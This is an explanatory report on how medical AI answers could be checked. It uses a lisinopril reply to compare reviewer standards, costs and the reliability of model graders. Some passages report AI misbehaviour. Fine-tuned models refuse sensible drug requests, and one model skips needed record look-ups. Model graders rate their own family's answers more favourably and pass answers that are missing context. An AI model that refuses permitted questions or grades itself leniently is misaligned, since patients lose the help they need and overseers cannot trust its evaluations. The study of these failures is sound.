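Reports of harm come after a patient has acted on an answer. To catch a wrong lisinopril dose earlier, a company has to decide what evidence to require, which reviewers to pay and how much time to give them. Organizations that already check medical claims have made these choices very differently. *Clinical‐Pharmacological Drug Information Center of Hannover Medical School* (Heck, Stichtenoth and colleagues, 2026) describes the current procedure at one such organization.

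| Case | Evidence | Reviewers | Time | Disagreements | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug labels | "Some basis to believe" for a side effect, more for a warning | FDA physicians, pharmacologists, toxicologists and statisticians | 6 or 10 months for a new drug | The company can argue, but the FDA can require changes | Companies must revise inaccurate labels |
| BNF | Product information for side effects, guidelines and studies for advice | At least three clinical writers | Not published | A senior writer or a committee decides | Monthly online updates |
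| Hannover drug information center | Product information, databases and textbooks | A resident or pharmacist, then a senior physician | About 30 to 120 minutes of work, with a reply in one to three workdays | The senior physician must sign | Weekly conferences discuss every answer |
| Google's contractors, 2023 | Current knowledge or a quick web search | Raters without medical expertise | Sometimes three minutes | Google uses ratings in aggregate | Not published |
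| Lyu and colleagues | Physicians' own judgement | Three physicians per preference, two per rubric | Roughly one or two minutes per reading | Majority vote on preferences, but both must approve a rubric | Up to three rounds before use |
| HealthBench ratings | Written criteria, with no reference document | Usually two physicians | Not published | Mostly unsettled | Not published |
| NOHARM | Specialists' judgement on a nine-point scale | Three physicians, at least two of them specialists | Not published | Only a unanimous rating counts as severe harm | New versions of the test |
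| Thai pharmacists' study | Compendia, product information and guidelines | Two pharmacists | Not published | Discussion or a third person | None, as it was a single study |

The physicians who worked for OpenAI and Lyu's team were far better qualified than Google's contractors, but the published procedures did not require them to check a drug label. The BNF's writers and the Thai pharmacists did have to consult a source.

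### How long drug questions take

Drug information centers provide the best data on working time. In early 2013, staff at eight Scandinavian centers recorded how long they spent on 718 questions, mostly from physicians about particular patients. *Factors associated with time consumption when answering drug-related queries* (Reppe, Spigset and colleagues, 2014) reports an average of 178 minutes and a range of 4 minutes to 42 hours. Each extra source staff consulted was associated with 28 more minutes, and badly conflicting literature with 139 more.

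Most questions about lisinopril are easier than that. Reppe and colleagues cite a US center where questions took an average of 142 minutes when staff had to evaluate research and 23 minutes when they didn't. *The Performance of Loghman-Hakim Drug and Poison Information Center* reports that staff at a Tehran center, whose callers were mainly patients and their relatives, answered about 98% of calls within 30 minutes. Promised response times are less informative because they include waiting. NHS SPS, the specialist pharmacy service of England's National Health Service, normally answers emailed questions within five working days and prioritizes urgent ones.

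More time doesn't necessarily produce a better answer. *Relationship Between Time Consumption and Quality of Responses to Drug-related Queries* (Reppe, Lydersen and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in which seven centers answered the same six questions and experts graded the replies. General practitioners gave slightly lower scores to replies that had taken longer, while clinical pharmacologists' scores showed no link with time. The staff were trained and could stop when they thought they had finished, so the result doesn't show that a three-minute limit is harmless. The experts criticized a few replies as poorly synthesized and less relevant, and none of those had a second person's signature. This is weak evidence for paying for a second reviewer rather than giving the first one more hours.

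Looking up a single fact is much faster. Rui, Garabedian and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of a Web-Based Reference Database With Natural Language Searching Capabilities*, timed 43 Boston clinicians as they searched a combined version of DynaMed and Micromedex. Pharmacists took an average of 2 minutes 26 seconds per question, and physicians and similar clinicians took 1 minute 40 seconds. The researchers picked questions that the database could answer and started timing only after the clinician had read the question. Some clinicians may have stopped at a wrong answer. Two minutes is therefore close to the minimum a reviewer needs to check one claim.

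### A standard for one lisinopril answer

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about lisinopril for high blood pressure. The chatbot replies that the usual starting dose is 10 mg a day, or 5 mg for people taking a diuretic. It adds that some people get a dry cough, that swelling of the face or throat is an emergency, and that nobody should take lisinopril with sacubitril. It ends with "Since you're otherwise healthy, 10 mg is right for you."

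The standard below is an illustration, and no regulator or company has adopted it. It divides the answer into five claims and adds a check for omissions.

| Part of the answer | Required source | Reviewer | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Dosing section of the current label, including exceptions | Pharmacist | 5 |
| Common reaction (cough) | Trial results on the label, compared with placebo | Pharmacist | 4 |
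| Rare serious reaction (swelling) | Warnings and contraindications on the label, plus recent safety notices from the regulator | Pharmacist | 5 |
| Interaction (sacubitril) | The label and a compendium | Pharmacist | 6 |
| Personal advice (10 mg is right for you) | The patient's kidney function, other medicines and pregnancy status, compared with the label | Physician or clinical pharmacist | 5 |
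| Omissions | A list of required points, written before anyone sees the answer | Either | 5 |

The total time is 30 minutes. At the speeds Rui and colleagues measured, five look-ups would take 8 to 12 minutes, leaving at least 18 to read the answer, compare it with the sources and write down reasons. One clinical pharmacist could do the whole review. The sources differ by type of claim, because a label is enough to support a listed side effect, but ruling out a side effect would take a large trial.

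For each claim, the reviewer would record "supported", "contradicted" or "unresolved", along with the source and its date. A hurried rater would probably approve the whole example answer, but this reviewer would pass the first four claims and mark the personal advice unresolved. The reviewer can't tell from "otherwise healthy" how well the patient's kidneys work or what else the patient takes. The answer would also fail the check for omissions if the patient could become pregnant, because it leaves out the label's boxed warning.

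A second reviewer would repeat the work without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts, and a third would settle any differences. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), two physicians graded most answers, and another graded the 2,770 of 18,000 that had no majority. The extra rating produced a majority for 91.6% of those. A majority can still be wrong, so the third reviewer should have to cite a source. Claims that remain unresolved could go to a drug information center, where they may take hours.

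### What the reviews would cost

Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, offers physicians $115 to $150 an hour in its 2026 listing *Medical Expert (M.D./D.O.)*. The work includes grading model answers and writing reference answers to grade them against. Applicants need board certification, an unrestricted license and current or recent clinical practice, although final-year residents can also apply. Mercor checks the license and has applicants take an AI interview of about 20 minutes. A broader listing, *Medical Expert*, covers pharmacists, nurses and other health professionals and mentions rates from $60 to $180. Both listings are for standing pools, so actual pay depends on the project. Neither states how long a rater gets per answer.

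Suppose two reviewers spend 30 minutes each, and a third spends another 30 minutes in 22.5% of cases, the rate at which OpenAI's physicians disagreed on HealthBench. The average time per answer is then:

2 × 0.5 + 0.225 × 0.5 = 1.11 hours

At Mercor's physician rates, that is about $128 to $167. The 22.5% disagreement rate applies to single criteria, though, and this answer has six parts to check. If each part had an independent 22.5% chance of disagreement, reviewers would disagree about at least one part in 78% of answers. But the third reviewer would only need to check the disputed parts, so the average extra time would still be just under seven minutes.

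| Type of review | Pay per answer |
|---|---|
| Three minutes at $14 an hour | $0.70 |
| Full standard at $24 an hour, as Lyu and colleagues paid physicians | $27 |
| Full standard at $115 to $150 an hour | $128 to $167 |
| Two hours at $100 an hour | $200 |

The last row comes from a real project. The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* reports that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer difficult questions in their fields, including medicine, and that each question took about two hours on average. These experts wrote answers, which is slower than grading them, but OpenAI was evidently willing to pay more for one good answer than the full standard would cost.

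A developer could hardly afford a full review for every rating. OpenAI's physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers, and reviewing them all to the full standard would cost $90 million to $117 million, excluding recruiters' fees. A test set of 500 medication answers would cost only $64,000 to $83,000. The price of one full review would buy about 180 to 240 three-minute ratings, but these wouldn't correct a mistake that most of the raters shared.

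### What model graders can take over

Model graders do best when they are given the facts and only need to compare answers against them. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI assistants for physicians in which a small OpenAI model graded each answer using the correct data from the patient's records and a list of rubric items. The grader agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 items. All the answers in this check came from one model, and the figure doesn't correct for chance agreement.

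Exam answers are harder to grade because people can phrase a correct answer in many ways. In Philipp and colleagues' study, the best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the consensus of ten physicians. Single physicians compared with the other nine averaged 0.709, so the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The weakest of the nine model graders scored 0.327.

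Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, found a kappa of 0.649 between medical experts and a DeepSeek grader. A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. The grader relied more than the experts did on overlap with the reference answer, and it often missed errors elsewhere in the answer. Such a grader might pass an answer about lisinopril because "10 mg" matches the reference, even if the answer also includes advice to double the dose after missing one.

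Agreement between model graders depends heavily on the type of medication claim. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compares three model graders on 1,200 answers. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.70 on whether an answer contained a risky statement about dosage and 0.62 for contraindications, but only 0.19 for high-alert medicines, which are especially dangerous when misused. Dosage statements contain recognizable words and numbers, while judging the risk of a high-alert medicine takes clinical knowledge. These figures don't show which grader was right, but with agreement of 0.19, at least some of them must often have been wrong.

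Graders may also be too lenient about missing context. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and checked whether models recognized that something was missing. Four model graders approved between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 responses, compared with 52% for the stricter of two independent clinicians. The other clinician approved 70%, so the gap depends partly on which clinician is used as the reference. Many of the cuts fell in the middle of a word, which is not how patients usually leave out information.

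A high overall agreement rate can hide this kind of leniency, because physicians mark most HealthBench criteria as met. In *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, the decisive measure is therefore agreement on the criteria that physicians marked as not met.

Graders are not always lenient. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, GPT-5 agreed with physicians less on what an answer should contain (0.768, corrected for chance) than on what it should avoid (0.920), apparently because the physicians awarded points more readily. This suggests that graders have more trouble with omissions, which cause most of the severe errors in NOHARM. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends comparing a grader with physicians separately on every criterion, and cites a study in which the best of five graders reproduced human ratings on only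 some of eleven criteria.

Adding graders doesn't help much. The best combination of five in Philipp and colleagues' study had a kappa only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone. Models can also give the same kind of problem very different harm scores. In Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's *No-Harm-Jury*, one of the five graders gave factual errors and similar problems only 40% of the average harm score.

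A company also shouldn't let its model grade its own answers. Philipp and colleagues tested five models for this bias, and four rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favorably than graders from other model families did. Afrasyab found a similar bias towards models from the same company.

A model grader could therefore check whether the dose in a lisinopril answer matches a passage from the label. For now, a pharmacist or physician should still decide whether that dose suits the patient and whether the list of required points is missing a warning.

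### Where models learn their facts

A critic could object that this checking is misdirected. A model gets lisinopril's usual starting dose of 10 mg from its training text or from a label it retrieves while answering, and one rater's verdict adds almost nothing to that information.

This is mostly true of the facts. The models Afrasyab tested did well on medical exam questions, and he concludes that their failures with incomplete messages came from poor calibration, not a lack of knowledge. But ratings influence how a model uses those facts, such as whether it mentions the lower dose for patients on a diuretic or asks about kidney disease first. GPT-4o could identify Zestril and lisinopril as the same drug, but it still explained why one was safer than the other.

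Retrieval doesn't solve this problem either. The assistants that Du and colleagues tested could look up everything they needed in a patient's records, yet they scored 26.4 points lower on average when they also had to question the patient. A hospital chatbot that took its answers from Micromedex left out part of what patients needed.

The objection is still a good reason to spend the money differently. Paying a physician $150 an hour to correct one number is poor value if software can fetch it from the label. The physician's time is better spent writing the list of required points and judging personal advice.

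### Whether strict review leads to refusals

A model trained under strict review may also stop answering. After the fine-tuning on illogical drug requests, GPT-4o mini refused a quarter of sensible ones. Du and colleagues found that models from outside China did better in Chinese than in English. In the cases Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in Chinese but failed in English, it had often skipped necessary look-ups in the patient's records, and it refused outright in 3%. Du and colleagues blame disclaimers in English training data, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

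Whether strict review has this effect depends on how the company scores a refusal. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and a refusal earns 0. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns q − (1 − q) × L points on average. Training then favors answering only when:

q > L / (1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong dose loses 9 and a refusal scores 0, the model should refuse unless it is at least 90% likely to be right. If refusing a reasonable question instead loses r points, the threshold falls to (L − r) / (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong dose. With L = 9 and r = 2, the threshold is 70%. A company can therefore keep a heavy penalty for wrong doses and still discourage needless refusals, but the lower threshold will let more wrong answers through.

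The model can often do better than refuse or guess by giving the doses on the label, explaining that the right one depends on the patient's kidney function and other medicines, and asking about both. The standard above would reward this answer, because reviewers judge each claim separately and count a missing dose as an omission. The company should also test the model on ordinary questions to catch any rise in refusals.

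### Checking a claim once

The easiest way to give experts more time is to stop asking them to check the same fact repeatedly. RELIS, Norway's network of drug information centers, keeps its answers in a searchable database, which held nearly 40,000 question-answer pairs according to *Benefits of a national network of drug information centres* (Schjøtt, 2016). *Review of Questions Concerning Clinical Drug Interactions in ADHD Treatment* reports that different physicians often ask RELIS about the same drug combinations. The specialist pharmacy service in England calls its similar approach "do once".

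Suppose a company chose 300 common medicines and wrote 50 claims about each, such as "the usual starting dose of lisinopril for adults with high blood pressure is 10 mg a day." If two reviewers spent 10 minutes each on every claim, and a third did the same for 22.5% of them, all 15,000 claims would take about 5,600 hours and cost $640,000 to $834,000 at Mercor's physician rates. Checking 5,000 separate answers to the full standard would cost the same amount. Once the claims were verified, a model grader could compare new answers with them, much like the comparison with patient records that worked well for Du and colleagues.

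Each claim would need a link to its source and date. When the FDA required new warnings about NAION in November 2026, these links would have let the company find every claim about semaglutide and similar drugs within minutes and withdraw the outdated ones.

Personal advice like "10 mg is right for you" can't go into such a collection because it needs a new check every time, unlike a reusable statement like "5 mg with a diuretic". RELIS makes a similar distinction, according to *Review of Clinical Questions Submitted to Norwegian Drug Information Centres*. It publishes selected answers, but only its staff can see those that lack general interest or are so specific that they might identify a patient.

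### Sampling and abstaining

Experts would still have to check whether the model grader was missing errors, which they could do by reviewing a random sample of the answers it had passed. If they found 6 dangerous errors among 300 answers, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. The reviews would cost $38,000 to $50,000. High-alert medicines should have a separate, larger sample, because graders often disagree about them and a random sample might include only a few.

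Human raters should also be free to abstain, but Google's 2024 rule against skipping discouraged this. In Philipp and colleagues' study, physicians could abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. On the hardest questions, a quarter of the physicians abstained at least 41% of the time, and another quarter abstained at most about 7% of the time.

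Seven of the nine model graders abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, never abstained. The two smallest models abstained more often, but not consistently more on harder questions. A company therefore can't rely on abstentions to identify the answers that need a pharmacist. It needs fixed rules, such as sending an answer to a pharmacist whenever it contains a claim outside the verified collection, involves a high-alert medicine or gets different verdicts from two companies' models.

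If a company pays human raters only for completed verdicts, a rater who doesn't know the right lisinopril dose earns more by guessing than by abstaining.
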